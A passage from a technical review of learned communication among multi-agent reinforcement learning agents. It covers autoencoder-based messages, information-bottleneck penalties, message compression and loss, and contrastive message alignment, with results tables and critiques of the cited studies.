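Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the raw observation as the target. Since training can't alter the observation, a constant output no longer gives a low loss. Each decoder also receives all the agents' messages, and the loss includes a second term that keeps the distribution of messages close to a chosen default. They note that their objective reduces to that of Lin and colleagues if one drops this term and gives each decoder only its own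 agent's message. The match is not quite exact, because Lin and colleagues' target is learned.

### Three tasks

Lin and colleagues tested every method with 10 random seeds and 100 episodes per seed.

The CIFAR game uses small photographs from ten classes. Two agents each see one photograph, exchange messages for five steps and then choose a class label. A correct label is worth 0.5, and the reward is 1 if both are correct. Random guessing therefore gives an average reward of about 0.1, and if the half-points add up, the average reward equals the share of correct labels.

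In FindGoal, three agents search a 15-by-15 grid with 25 obstacles for a single goal. Each agent sees a 7-by-7 patch centred on itself. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and each gets another 1 if all three arrive within 512 steps. All three agents arrived in time under every method, so the methods are compared by how many steps the team took. The third task is RedBlueDoors.

The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. The second row is essentially RIAL with a newer learning algorithm and no shared weights, and the third adds the objectives of Eccles and colleagues. The next four rows are controls without an autoencoder, in which agents sent something from inside their policy network.

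| What the agents sent | CIFAR game, reward | RedBlueDoors, reward | FindGoal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 0.123 ± 0.096 | 169.0 ± 26.8 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 ± 0.013 | 0.174 ± 0.009 | 184.8 ± 25.2 |
| The same, with signalling and listening objectives | 0.142 ± 0.019 | 0.729 ± 0.072 | 158.0 ± 12.3 |
| Policy state passed through an extra layer, rounded | 0.107 ± 0.021 | 0.382 ± 0.022 | 188.3 ± 33.6 |
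| A narrowed last policy layer, rounded | 0.129 ± 0.034 | 0.714 ± 0.073 | 160.0 ± 13.0 |
| The first few numbers of the last policy layer, rounded | 0.092 ± 0.012 | 0.739 ± 0.080 | 228.6 ± 21.3 |
| The whole last policy layer, unrounded | 0.346 ± 0.070 | 0.912 ± 0.046 | 111.1 ± 26.1 |
| Autoencoder message | 0.348 ± 0.041 | 0.984 ± 0.002 | 103.5 ± 20.2 |

On every task, the autoencoder beat every other method that used equally short messages, and the intervals don't overlap. Its teams finished FindGoal in 39% fewer steps than teams without messages, and they almost never failed in RedBlueDoors.

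A team can solve RedBlueDoors without messages, since one agent could open both doors in the right order while the other stayed away. The agents without communication, which scored 0.123, therefore failed to find a workable strategy even though one exists. Part of the autoencoder's advantage may be that a reliable message makes such a strategy easier to learn.

The CIFAR result is the least impressive in absolute terms, since a reward of 0.348 means that roughly two labels in three were wrong. A likely reason is that the reconstruction loss gives no extra weight to the object's class. If the overall brightness of a photograph accounts for much of the variation in its features, the encoder lowers the loss by using bits to encode brightness, and an aeroplane and a ship against the same sky may get the same message. The channel was large enough, since each message had ten bits and naming one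 of ten classes takes 3.3. The five steps add little, because the message depends only on the photograph, which doesn't change, so a trained sender presumably sends the same message every time.

In one control, agents sent the whole last layer of their policy network, unrounded, and did about as well in the CIFAR game as agents that sent ten autoencoded bits. Nothing in the reward had encouraged those networks to preserve information about the sender's own photograph, but the layer carried enough of it to roughly match the autoencoder's score. A convolutional network with little useful training still responds differently to different pictures. So in this game the autoencoder probably contributed more by preserving the features' existing information in ten bits than by improving the features. The other controls, which also had to send short rounded messages but produced them without a reconstruction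 loss, stayed between 0.092 and 0.129.

Lin and colleagues regard the full policy layer as an upper bound on what communication could achieve, and emphasise that short discrete messages came close to it. In RedBlueDoors, the short messages did better, at 0.984 against 0.912 for the policy layer. This may be because the policy layer keeps changing with the sender's behaviour throughout training, whereas the code for a given view may settle earlier.

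The training curves are consistent with the idea that receivers need a stable code. The teams' performance improved sharply only after the reconstruction loss was low. This is weak evidence on its own, because most quantities improve during training and a loss with a learned target can fall for trivial reasons.

Lo and colleagues later re-ran the method with several changes. Their messages were continuous, so they needed no rounding, and in FindGoal each agent saw only a 3-by-3 patch. Across three tasks, the autoencoder came second to their own contrastive method. It outperformed DIAL, even though DIAL has the advantage of passing gradients between agents. The autoencoder's benefit therefore doesn't depend on one team's implementation or on discrete messages.

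Some baselines described as autoencoders differ from this method. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its language-using agents with a baseline that adds an autoencoding objective to agents that already learn their messages through gradients from other agents. A poor result for that baseline wouldn't show that training senders on reconstruction alone works poorly, because combining the two training signals may itself be harmful.

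### Adding reward to the sender's training

An autoencoder's training doesn't account for which parts of the observation matter to the team, so Lin and colleagues tried using reward to refine the messages. They added a second recurrent policy on top of the autoencoder's code to choose the messages, and it learned from reward separately from the policy that chose actions. Performance fell in the CIFAR game and RedBlueDoors and stayed about the same in FindGoal.

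Continuing training for up to a million iterations did not help. Alternating between the two kinds of training, freezing one part until the loss of the other had stabilised, did not improve performance in the phases that optimised for reward either.

They hypothesize that the rewards for communicating correlate too weakly with what the sender sees, so the reward signal produces conflicting updates and makes learning noisier. In their view, this brings back the joint exploration problem. That is plausible because the new policy sits between the autoencoder and the channel. It can start by sending messages that have little to do with the autoencoder's code, leaving the receiver to interpret noise again.

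The design doesn't rule out that reward-based refinement would work if it started from the autoencoder's messages and changed them only slightly. Lo and colleagues tested something closer to this by sending DIAL's gradients from the receivers into the sender's message network while it was also learning to reconstruct. As before, the combination generally did worse, except in FindGoal, where it did about as well. They suggest that the two kinds of gradient clash, but say that the effect "is still not fully understood".

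Two research teams found the same pattern with different ways of applying reward, so the harm is probably not specific to one design. Neither result shows that reconstruction yields the best possible messages. The CIFAR agents got two labels in three wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve. The attempt to find better messages by reinforcement learning failed, but it was made while the receivers were still learning to read them.

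### What the ten bits recorded

To find out what the messages contained, Lin and colleagues collected about 4,096 of them from ten episodes of RedBlueDoors. They used t-SNE to map the messages in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. They then looked at the images that went with each group. One cluster corresponded to moments when neither agent could see a door, and another to the red door being open. They concluded that the clusters matched meaningful phases of the task and suggested that the second might be a signal to open the blue door.

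The first label can't be quite right, because a message depends only on the sender's own image, not on what the other agent sees. The cluster must stand for something like "no door in my view". The patches are so small that neither agent sees a door for much of an episode, so the label would fit most of the examples even though the messages encode only what the sender sees.

"The red door is open" similarly differs from "open the blue door". Training the autoencoder to reconstruct the image encourages it to encode the first, because an open door changes the image. The second depends on how the receiver uses the message. One could distinguish the two by sending a receiver the open-door code while the red door is still shut. A receiver that treats the code as an instruction should open the blue door, which would end the episode without a reward.

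The messages would form clusters even if no agent read them. Similar pictures give similar features, and an autoencoder that reconstructs features well will usually give them similar codes. The phases of this task look different, so grouping messages by picture also groups them by phase. The clusters are therefore evidence of positive signalling, which Lin and colleagues say the reconstruction loss builds in.

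A probe gives a stricter test of content, because researchers decide in advance which fact to look for and measure accuracy on messages not used to train the probe. Lo and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict which of five regions of the map contained the goal, using autoencoder messages that agents in FindGoal had sent while the goal was in view. It was right 76% of the time, against 20% for chance, even though each view was centred on the sender. The probe had the same form as the network the agents used to read messages, so a receiver could in principle have extracted the same fact.

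Yet the probe did about equally well, at 78%, on messages from agents trained with Eccles and colleagues' listening objective, and those agents performed worse on the task. Evidently, having the goal's location in the messages doesn't determine how well a team does.

As evidence that receivers used the messages, Lin and colleagues measured the entropy of the receiver's action probabilities, which is low when the receiver strongly prefers one action. They averaged this entropy over 256 episodes of each gridworld task, aligned at the moment when the sender should have had something to report. In RedBlueDoors, this was the opening of the red door, and they measured the agent that later opened the blue one. In FindGoal, they aligned the episodes at the arrivals of the first two agents and measured the third. The entropy fell sharply once the first agent had opened the red door or reached the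 goal, while agents without the autoencoder kept acting almost randomly.

We would expect this drop if the receiver were using the message to decide what to do, but it could have other causes too. In FindGoal, the last agent may already be close enough to see the goal when the others arrive. The comparison with agents trained without the autoencoder doesn't rule this out, because those agents were worse at the task in general and may have been less decisive for that reason. The RedBlueDoors result is harder to explain this way, because an agent at the blue door can't see the red one open. The doors are on opposite sides of the grid, and the agents' views are tiny.

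The reward is better evidence of positive listening. Adding the channel raised the reward by 0.266 ± 0.058 in the CIFAR game and by 0.807 ± 0.185 in RedBlueDoors. In the CIFAR game, the message is the only source of information about the other agent's photograph, so receivers must have used it to beat chance. Lin and colleagues did not report replacing the messages of trained teams. Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced them with random messages and with zeros in tests of their related method, and performance dropped significantly in both cases.

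### Limits and later work

Lin and colleagues limit their results to agents that all have the same architecture and autoencoding loss, broadcast what they see indiscriminately, and cooperate fully.

The first may be less restrictive than it sounds. Receivers already learn to interpret each teammate's bits separately, and that process doesn't use the layers that produced them. A sender with a different image encoder should therefore be no harder to read, provided that its messages have the expected length and its features retain the relevant facts. This is an inference from the design, and their experiments did not test it. Sur and colleagues did not test it either, despite the "heterogenous platforms" in their title. Their simulated military units differ in capabilities such as field of view, but all run the same network weights.

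The sender transmits at every step, even if nothing has changed, and it allocates bits to help reconstruction, regardless of what the receiver needs. Kapoor, Bhisikar and Freed (2025), in *Learning What To Say And How Precisely*, observe that earlier remedies for such indiscriminate broadcasting mostly let agents decide whether to send a message. Their own agents also learn how precisely to send it, including how many bits to use. The paper trains messages end to end rather than with an autoencoder, so it does not show how an autoencoder could become selective.

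Full cooperation is the condition that later work has most clearly relaxed. In one of Yoshida and Taniguchi's tasks, two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 for the correct choice and −0.1 for the wrong one. Only one agent sees which side is correct, and it earns nothing extra by telling the other. When the agents learned messages from reward, as they would any other action, they did no better than a pair without a channel. With Yoshida and Taniguchi's reconstruction-based messages, the combined reward came close to the maximum of 2.

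In a second task, the sender stays in one place and sees where a reward is buried in a 4-by-4 grid. The other agent has to find the spot and dig, and the sender receives no reward whatever happens. Reconstruction-based messages again helped, but messages learned from reward did not.

This works because the sender's training doesn't use its reward, which is also why the result doesn't extend to opponents. The sender wouldn't gain by misleading the receiver in either task, and Yoshida and Taniguchi exclude direct competition from their setting. A sender that could gain from a false report would have to depart from its reconstruction objective to make one, and a receiver that had learned to trust the code would have no defence. Lin and colleagues raise this danger, and say that deploying the method among adversaries would require either keeping them out or finding counter-strategies.

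## How far a message can be compressed

A reconstruction objective does not prioritise the facts a teammate needs. Suppose the robot at the corner sees a red wall and a blocked corridor, and the receiver only has to decide whether to enter that corridor. One bit would be enough, but a sender trained on reconstruction also uses part of its message to encode the wall's colour.

One way to resolve the conflict is to train the message on the team's task while charging the sender for information. Training then minimises

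$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, I(O;M),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is low when the team does well, $I(O;M)$ is the mutual information between observation and message, and $\beta$ sets the price of information. A fact stays in the message only if it improves the team's results by more than it costs. With $\beta = 0$ information is free, and with a very large $\beta$ the sender does best to say nothing.

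Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, trained agents this way and justified the penalty using communication theory. A radio link of fixed bandwidth carries a limited number of bits per second, so once the transmitter rounds the messages to a fixed step size, their entropy has to stay below a limit.

### The information cost of a message

A real number sent without noise can carry unlimited information, since a sender could encode a whole image in its decimal places. To keep the information finite, the sender adds noise. Its network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the message, and the sender draws the number from the normal distribution with those parameters.

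The exact mutual information is hard to compute because it depends on how messages are distributed over all observations. Researchers therefore compare each message distribution with a fixed one, called the prior, that ignores the observation. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If $p(m \mid o)$ is the message distribution for observation $o$, $p(m)$ its average over observations and $q$ the prior, then

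$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(m \mid o)\,\|\,q)\big] = I(O;M) + \mathrm{KL}(p(m)\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is never negative, so the average divergence from the prior is at least as large as the mutual information. Reducing the divergence therefore limits how much the message can reveal.

For one number and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

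For $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the KL divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(0.25 + 1 - 1 + \ln 4) = 0.82$ nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so this is about 1.2 bits.

Suppose the sender uses $\mu = 1$ for a blocked corridor and $\mu = -1$ for a clear one, each equally likely, with $\sigma = 0.5$ for both. Each message then has a KL divergence of 1.2 bits from the prior, although the sender has only one bit to report. The mutual information is about 0.91 bits, because the noise sometimes pushes a message across zero. The rest of the divergence arises because the messages cluster around 1 and −1 instead of following the prior's bell curve.

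A receiver that decodes the number by its sign is wrong 2.3% of the time. If the sender moves its means to 0.5 and −0.5, the KL divergence from the prior falls to 0.44 nats and the error rate rises to 15.9%. If it sends noise from the prior, the divergence is zero and the receiver has to guess. If each error adds 1 to the task loss and these are the only three options, the first is best when $\beta$ is below about 0.36, the second is best from there up to about 0.77, and sending noise is best above that.

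A second number that encoded the wall's colour in the same way would add another 0.82 nats to the penalty without preventing any errors. If the penalty has any positive weight, training pushes that number towards $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, where it adds nothing to the penalty. A reconstruction objective does not push redundant numbers towards these values.

### Variational message encoding

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added this penalty to an existing system called GACG, which learns a sparse graph of which agents should communicate. Their method, BVME, works as follows:

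1. Each agent's encoder shortens its observation, and two graph layers combine the result with features from linked teammates.
2. Two small networks turn the combined vector into a mean and a variance for each number in the message.
3. The program draws the message as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Written this way, the message lets gradients pass back to $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
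4. The agent's Q-network takes in its observation and $z$. The training loss adds the KL penalty, averaged over agents and time steps.

The noise enters after the graph layers have combined the teammates' features, so the penalty limits what an agent's decision can draw from the combined vector. This may differ from what the agents send each other. According to the paper's appendix, the graph layers are 128 numbers wide in every experiment, so agents that exchanged the first layer's output would send much more than the compressed size.

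Most of the tests used combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. In another test, ten slow predators chased three faster prey. Message size is given as a percentage of the observation's length, so at 5%, a predator's 55-number observation would shrink to a message of about 3 numbers. The table gives win rates on two StarCraft maps, averaged over five runs. On 3s5z, the team has eight units of two types, and on 8m_vs_9m, eight marines fight nine.

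| Method | Message size | Win rate, 3s5z | Win rate, 8m_vs_9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACG, no penalty | 30% | 0.868 | 0.788 |
| BVME | 10% | 0.868 | 0.783 |
| BVME | 7.5% | 0.873 | 0.802 |
| BVME | 5% | 0.916 | 0.841 |

The penalised teams matched or nearly matched GACG with a third of the message size, and beat it with a sixth. With both methods at a message size of 5%, BVME's final win rates on these maps were 5 to 10% higher. Its advantage over all of training was largest at message sizes of 5% or less. At 12.5 and 15%, GACG was slightly ahead on 8m_vs_9m.

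The benefit also depended on how many teammates each agent heard from. In a system where all agents communicate with each other, adding the penalty left the win rate on 3s5z at 0.86 and raised it on 8m_vs_9m only from 0.80 to 0.82. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent that hears from many teammates can make up for a poor message from any one of them.

The shortest messages did best, which is odd because a longer message can always carry the same content. The penalty and its noise may help by keeping the Q-networks from overfitting, apart from any effect on communication. The win rate on 8m_vs_9m also depended on tuning, ranging from 0.783 or lower to 0.882 across nine combinations of penalty weight and prior width. That spread is as large as the advantage over GACG. The paper reports no corruption test.

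One comparison shows that the noise matters. A variant trained with the same penalty, but with the Q-network receiving $\mu$ instead of the noisy $z$, reached win rates of about 0.82 and 0.72 on the two maps, against 0.88 and 0.80 for the full method. A likely reason is that the encoder can shrink $\mu$ while the Q-network scales it back up. Without noise, small numbers carry as much information as large ones, so the penalty falls but the message keeps its content. Duan and colleagues instead say that the variant can shrink $\sigma$ to zero and put all the detail into $\mu$. This is less likely because the logarithm in their penalty grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

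The penalty in these experiments doesn't measure how many bits the agents transmit. The priors were very narrow, with $\sigma_0$ between 0.005 and 0.02, while the lower limit on $\sigma$ is about 0.08 in the appendix and 0.01 in the main text. With the appendix's limit and $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, a number with mean 0 and the least permitted noise would add about 31 nats to the penalty while carrying no information. After training, the agents also use $\mu$ without noise, so a real radio would have to round each number.

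Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measure message size in bits in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*. Their sender computes a latent vector, finds the nearest of 16 learned vectors and transmits that vector's index, which takes 4 bits. A second network, the gate, controls whether the sender transmits anything.

On the coordination tasks, these agents succeeded 38.8% of the time with 800 bits per episode. Agents that always communicated succeeded 35.2% of the time with 2,800 bits, and agents without a channel succeeded 13.8% of the time. When trained without the two penalties on sending, the agents used 2,891 bits and their success rate fell to 35.2%. Every message is 4 bits long, so the penalties reduced the bits used only by reducing the number of messages, from roughly 720 per episode to 200.

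Their information penalty applies to the latent vector before it is rounded to the nearest of the 16 vectors, so the penalty is also only a proxy for the number of bits sent. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the index of the chosen vector keeps 85 to 95% of the information in the latent vector.

### Messages that help predict the next observation

A sender can also be trained on a task between reconstruction and reward maximisation. MARC, from *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026), trains messages to help predict what an agent will observe next. This favours information about change over static detail such as the colour of a wall.

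MARC builds messages with attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted average and learns the weights. Each agent $j$ turns its observation history into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Agent $i$ turns a first draft of its message into a query $q_i$. The message is then

$$m_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger the better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, and the weights sum to 1. Agent $i$'s message therefore contains information from its teammates as well as its own. To compute it without a central computer, agent $i$ would first need every teammate's key and value. The attention vectors have 64 numbers each and the finished message only 10, so this earlier exchange could cost more than the message itself. Pina and colleagues count only the finished message.

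A recurrent network then receives the previous observations and messages and predicts the next observation. Training adds its squared error to the usual reinforcement learning loss. Pina and colleagues tested MARC in StarCraft and several grid worlds, and reported most results as learning curves. In one grid world, four agents had to catch two prey, and the team lost points whenever an agent tried to catch one alone. At the two harsher penalties, only MARC and CommNet, one of the other communication methods, succeeded. Communication made little difference on one of the easier StarCraft maps.

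#### What the theorem establishes

Pina and colleagues motivate the prediction loss with a theorem. If $o_t$ is the current observation, $o_{t+1}$ the next one and $m_t$ an encoding of the observations, then

$$H(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) \ge H(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t),$$

where $H(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. They conclude that the message reduces uncertainty about the next observation.

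The inequality is correct, but it holds for any message, including random noise, because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty. It therefore doesn't show that the message helps. If the message is a fixed function of the observation, $m_t = g(o_t)$, anyone who knows $o_t$ can already work out $m_t$, so the two sides are equal and the gain is zero.

For example, suppose a teammate is equally likely to appear or not appear in a robot's next picture, and the current picture gives no clue. A message computed only from the current picture can't reduce this one bit of uncertainty, however elaborate the encoder. Adding the robot's own earlier observations wouldn't help either, since the recurrent predictor has already received them. A message that includes the teammate's position and heading could remove the uncertainty. MARC's messages can contain such information because attention mixes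 in the teammates' values.

Any reduction in entropy has to come from other agents' information. A lower prediction error is weaker evidence that the message carries such information, because entropy describes an ideal predictor and MARC's predictor is a network of limited size. That network might also predict better because a redundant message presents the observation in a more convenient form. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing the teammates' values from the average and measuring the error again.

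Pina and colleagues also compared messages from agents trained with and without the prediction loss. With the loss, the numbers in the messages stayed roughly between −4 and 4 instead of −10 and 10, and their differential entropy (entropy for continuous quantities) was about 1.3 instead of 2.1. Pina and colleagues took this to mean that the messages were less ambiguous. But simply dividing every number by 2.5 would shrink the range about as much and lower differential entropy by 0.92 nats, more than the measured drop, without removing any information. Smaller numbers don't make a message more precise, though they do save bits on a radio that rounds to a fixed step, as in the argument of Wang, He and colleagues.

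#### Dropping part of the message

To test smaller messages, Pina and colleagues applied the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool for compressing images and sound. It rewrites a list of $C$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_C$ as weights $w_0, \dots, w_{C-1}$ on $C$ cosine waves:

$$w_k = 2\sum_{j=1}^{C} x_j \cos\big(\pi k\,(j-\tfrac{1}{2})/C\big).$$

The sender transmits only some of the weights, and the receiver applies the inverse transform with the missing ones set to zero. For the two-number message (3, 1), the weights are 8 and about 2.8. If the sender drops the second weight, the receiver recovers (2, 2). This preserves the average of the two numbers but not their difference, so if the difference encoded the blocked corridor, the receiver loses that information.

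The MARC paper tests compression levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. According to its main description, these leave 8, 6, 4 and 2 of the ten numbers in each message, but the figure captions describe the percentages as the share that remains. The results appear only as learning curves. Performance generally fell as compression increased, but the teams still learned at every level. On one StarCraft map, even with compressed messages, the version of MARC built on a simpler learning algorithm performed far better than that algorithm without communication.

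This would be more surprising if the code had been learned without compression. The agents trained with the transform in place, so the sender could learn to put useful information into the weights that are kept. Keeping six fixed weights out of ten is then much like giving the agents a six-number message from the start.

### When messages are lost

Compression removes redundancy, so losing any one number from a message may matter more. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) distinguishes compression from robustness. Its method randomly drops messages during training, raises the reward when actions depend on intact messages, and lowers it when they depend on damaged ones.

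In a chase game, ordinary communicating agents averaged a reward of 75.9 with a perfect channel and 1.5 when most messages were lost. Agents trained with the new method averaged 134.7 and 138.0 under the same conditions, though the standard deviations are around 90. Their average reward can't depend much on the content of the messages, since it didn't fall when most of them were lost.

The collapse of the ordinary agents may not reflect lost content either. Agents trained without communication scored 71.2 under the same heavy loss, almost as much as the communicating agents scored with a perfect channel, but only 5.2 when the channel worked. Each team may have failed because it received inputs it had never met in training. The communicating agents had never met missing messages, and the other team had never received messages at all. Lowe and colleagues warned that corruption tests that replace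 messages with zeros can have this same problem.

### Information that a receiver cannot use

The information cost measures what an ideal reader could learn from a message. Information is recoverable if some decoder, however complex, could extract it. It is usable if the actual receiver can turn it into the right action. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between recoverable and usable information can be almost as large as possible.

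Let $C$ be everything the sender knows, $X$ what the receiver sees for itself, and $Z$ the information that determines the receiver's best next action. A message $M$ is Bayes-sufficient if

$$I(Z; C \mid X, M) = 0,$$

which means that someone who has $X$ and $M$ would learn nothing more about $Z$ from the sender's full knowledge. They also require $H(M) \le \alpha H(C)$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, so that the message is a real compression.

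The proof uses a receiver that can only compare a number with a threshold. Suppose the sender knows a whole number $Y$ from 0 to 7, with each value equally likely, along with some irrelevant detail. The right action is "go" if $Y$ is at least 4 and "stop" otherwise. If the receiver is given $Y$ itself, it sets its threshold between 3 and 4 and is always right.

Now the sender drops the irrelevant detail and relabels $Y$, sending 0, 2, 4 and 6 for the four "stop" values and 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the four "go" values. The message is Bayes-sufficient because an even number always means "stop" and an odd number always means "go". But the right actions alternate along the number line, so any single threshold gets at least 3 of the 8 values wrong. With $2m$ values, the lowest error rate for a single threshold is $(m-1)/(2m)$, which approaches 50%, the rate of random guessing, as $m$ grows.

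For a given compression, Xie and colleagues state the net benefit over sending everything as

$$\Delta U = \text{tax saved} - \text{information omitted} - \text{decoder mismatch}.$$

The tax is the extra loss from using the deployed receiver instead of the best receiver of the same limited kind. Decoder mismatch is how much harder it is for receivers of that kind to use the compressed message than the original. A Bayes-sufficient message makes the second term zero but not the third.

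The experiments tested pretrained language models exchanging text, not reinforcement learning agents exchanging learned vectors. Neither model in a pair was trained on the other's messages. In the main setup, a large Qwen model sent up to 128 tokens (word fragments) to a smaller one, which had to name the next action and its target file or tool.

On ContextBench, a test of finding the relevant code in a software project, the receiver was right 63.3% of the time on its own, 29.4% with the sender's entire context and 77.5% with the short message. The ranking was the same on steps where all the inputs were fairly short, so an overfull input doesn't fully explain the poor result with the entire context. On ToolSandbox, a test of using software tools, the message lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%. That drop doesn't demonstrate the theorem, because some of the messages were wrong. In one published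 example, the receiver chose the right weather tool by itself and then followed the sender's advice to read old messages instead.

In another experiment, which comes closer to the theorem, Xie and colleagues kept the recommendation the same but replaced its plain field names and action words with indirect labels. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on ContextBench and from 100% to 96.5% on ToolSandbox. It fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service test and stayed at 98.5% on a test of function calls. These losses are much smaller than the theorem's worst case.

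Xie and colleagues also gave identical messages to eight receivers. The small Qwen model named the right file 72.8% of the time, and when it did, it almost always chose the right action too. Another model, GLM-5, named the right file 74.1% of the time but got both the file and the action right only 38.2% of the time. They treat this as a failure to turn recovered information into action. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since GLM-5 often chose to read a file when the expected answer was to edit it. In one example, it explained that it wanted to examine the code before fixing it, which is reasonable.

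For agents that learn together, the gap should usually be smaller, because the receiver can adapt to the sender's code and the team's reward favours codes the receiver can use. But the receiver's capacity still matters. A network could handle the relabelled numbers by combining several thresholds, one for each point where the right action changes, but eight messages would take seven thresholds, compared with one for the original number. An information penalty doesn't discourage codes that are hard to decode, because relabelling leaves the mutual information unchanged. It also doesn't distinguish "blocked on my left" from "blocked on your left", which take the same number of bits.

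## Messages trained to describe the situation all agents share

An autoencoder ties a message to one agent's view, so two robots on opposite sides of a wall learn to describe different scenes. Researchers have tried two ways to tie messages to the agents' shared situation instead. Contrastive methods train agents to send similar messages when they are in the same episode at about the same time. Other methods train the receiver to infer the state of the whole world from the messages it receives.

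### Messages as views of one state

Lo and colleagues call their method Communication Alignment Contrastive Learning (CACL). Contrastive learning pulls the codes of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. In work on images, the related inputs are usually altered copies of one photograph. CACL uses the agents' observations instead, since each is an incomplete view of the same state.

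Every agent keeps the messages that it sent and received over a batch of episodes. For a message $m$, the positives $H(m)$ are all the other messages that any agent sent in the same episode within $w$ steps of it. The set $K(m)$ contains every other message in the batch, including the positives. The loss for $m$ is

$$\ell(m) = -\frac{1}{|H(m)|}\sum_{h \in H(m)} \log \frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k \in K(m)} \exp(m\cdot k/\eta)},$$

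and training minimises the sum over all messages. Because the program first scales every message to length 1, $m \cdot h$ is the cosine of the angle between two messages, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The number $\eta$, called the temperature, is 0.1, and the window is 5 steps. Lo and colleagues describe the negatives as messages from other episodes, but the formula also counts messages from the same episode that fall outside the window.

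Suppose a message $m$ has one positive, with a cosine of 0.9, and two negatives, with cosines of 0.7 and 0.2. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives 9, 7 and 2, and the exponentials are about 8,103, 1,097 and 7. The positive has 88% of the total, so the loss is $-\ln 0.88 = 0.13$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the positive's cosine is −1.20, so training pulls $m$ and the positive closer together. The derivatives for the negatives are 1.19 and 0.008, so training mostly pushes away the negative that is more similar to $m$. With a temperature of 1, the negatives' derivatives would be 0.35 and 0.21, and training would push them away more evenly.

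If every message were identical, all three cosines would be 1 and the loss would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A constant message is therefore a poor solution for this loss, although it can reduce a reconstruction loss with a learned target to zero.

Each agent computes this loss from its own records and uses it to update only the layers that produce its messages. The rest of the agent learns from reward. No gradients pass between agents. For the loss, each agent needs only its record of which messages belong to the same episode and when they arrived, not the true state.

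### A common code within the team

The contrastive loss also reduces code mismatch. If one agent swapped two coordinates of its messages, a reconstruction loss would not change, but the agent's messages would usually become less similar to its teammates', so its contrastive loss would rise. If the whole team made the same swap, every cosine similarity between messages would stay the same. The loss therefore encourages a team to share one code but does not determine which code.

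Lo and colleagues measured agreement by feeding the same observations to every agent in a team and computing the cosine similarity between the resulting messages. The average ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 across three tasks for contrastive teams, from 0.80 to 0.89 for autoencoder teams and from 0.50 to 0.69 for DIAL. These values overstate agreement because each message consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, so no cosine can be negative. Two unrelated messages made of uniformly random numbers would average more than 0.7. Agents that all sent one constant message would score 1, so the measure does not show what the messages encode.

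Agents from separate training runs still could not work together. In Find-Goal, the search task that Lin and colleagues introduced, teams of such agents averaged 469 steps out of a maximum of 512 with contrastive training and 480 with autoencoder training.

### Results and probes

Lo and colleagues trained six teams with each method on three tasks:

- **Traffic-Junction.** Five cars, each with a short range of vision, choose between gas and brake and must cross a junction without colliding.
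- **Predator-Prey.** Four agents on a 7-by-7 grid have to surround two moving prey completely, one at a time, and can't see each other.
- **Find-Goal.** Three agents search for a goal, and each sees only a 3-by-3 patch of the grid.

CACL's lead was small in Traffic-Junction, where agents without a channel already did well, and largest in Find-Goal. The table shows how often teams caught both prey. It also shows how well probes could predict from Find-Goal messages whether the sender saw the goal and, if so, which of five map regions contained it. The one-layer probe can use only simple combinations of the message's numbers.

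| Method | Both prey caught | Goal in view, one-layer probe | Goal region, one-layer probe | Goal region, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 33% | 94% | 52% | 68% |
| Listening objective | 50% | 97% | 54% | 78% |
| Autoencoder | 52% | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| CACL | 67% | 88% | 79% | 91% |

CACL's advantage over the autoencoder in Predator-Prey could be chance. Each percentage comes from 60 episodes, so CACL's teams caught both prey in 40 and the autoencoder's teams in 31. That is a small gap, especially since each figure comes from only six training runs. Teams without a channel caught both in 29, so the autoencoder's messages seem to have added almost nothing.

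Having many positives per message appears to matter. With three agents and $w = 5$, the formula gives a message up to 32 positives, 22 of them from teammates. When Lo and colleagues allowed only one positive per message in Predator-Prey, where each capture is worth 10, the average reward fell to 1.4.

The probe results suggest a tradeoff, since CACL's messages made the goal's region much easier to decode but its visibility somewhat harder. A two-layer probe could still detect visibility 98% of the time, so the messages still contained that information.

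The loss is a likely explanation. The goal stays in one place throughout an episode, but its location varies between episodes. A message that encodes the location therefore resembles others from the same episode and differs from those of other episodes, which lowers the loss. In contrast, one agent may see the goal while a teammate sees only floor, so encoding whether the goal is in view makes their messages less alike.

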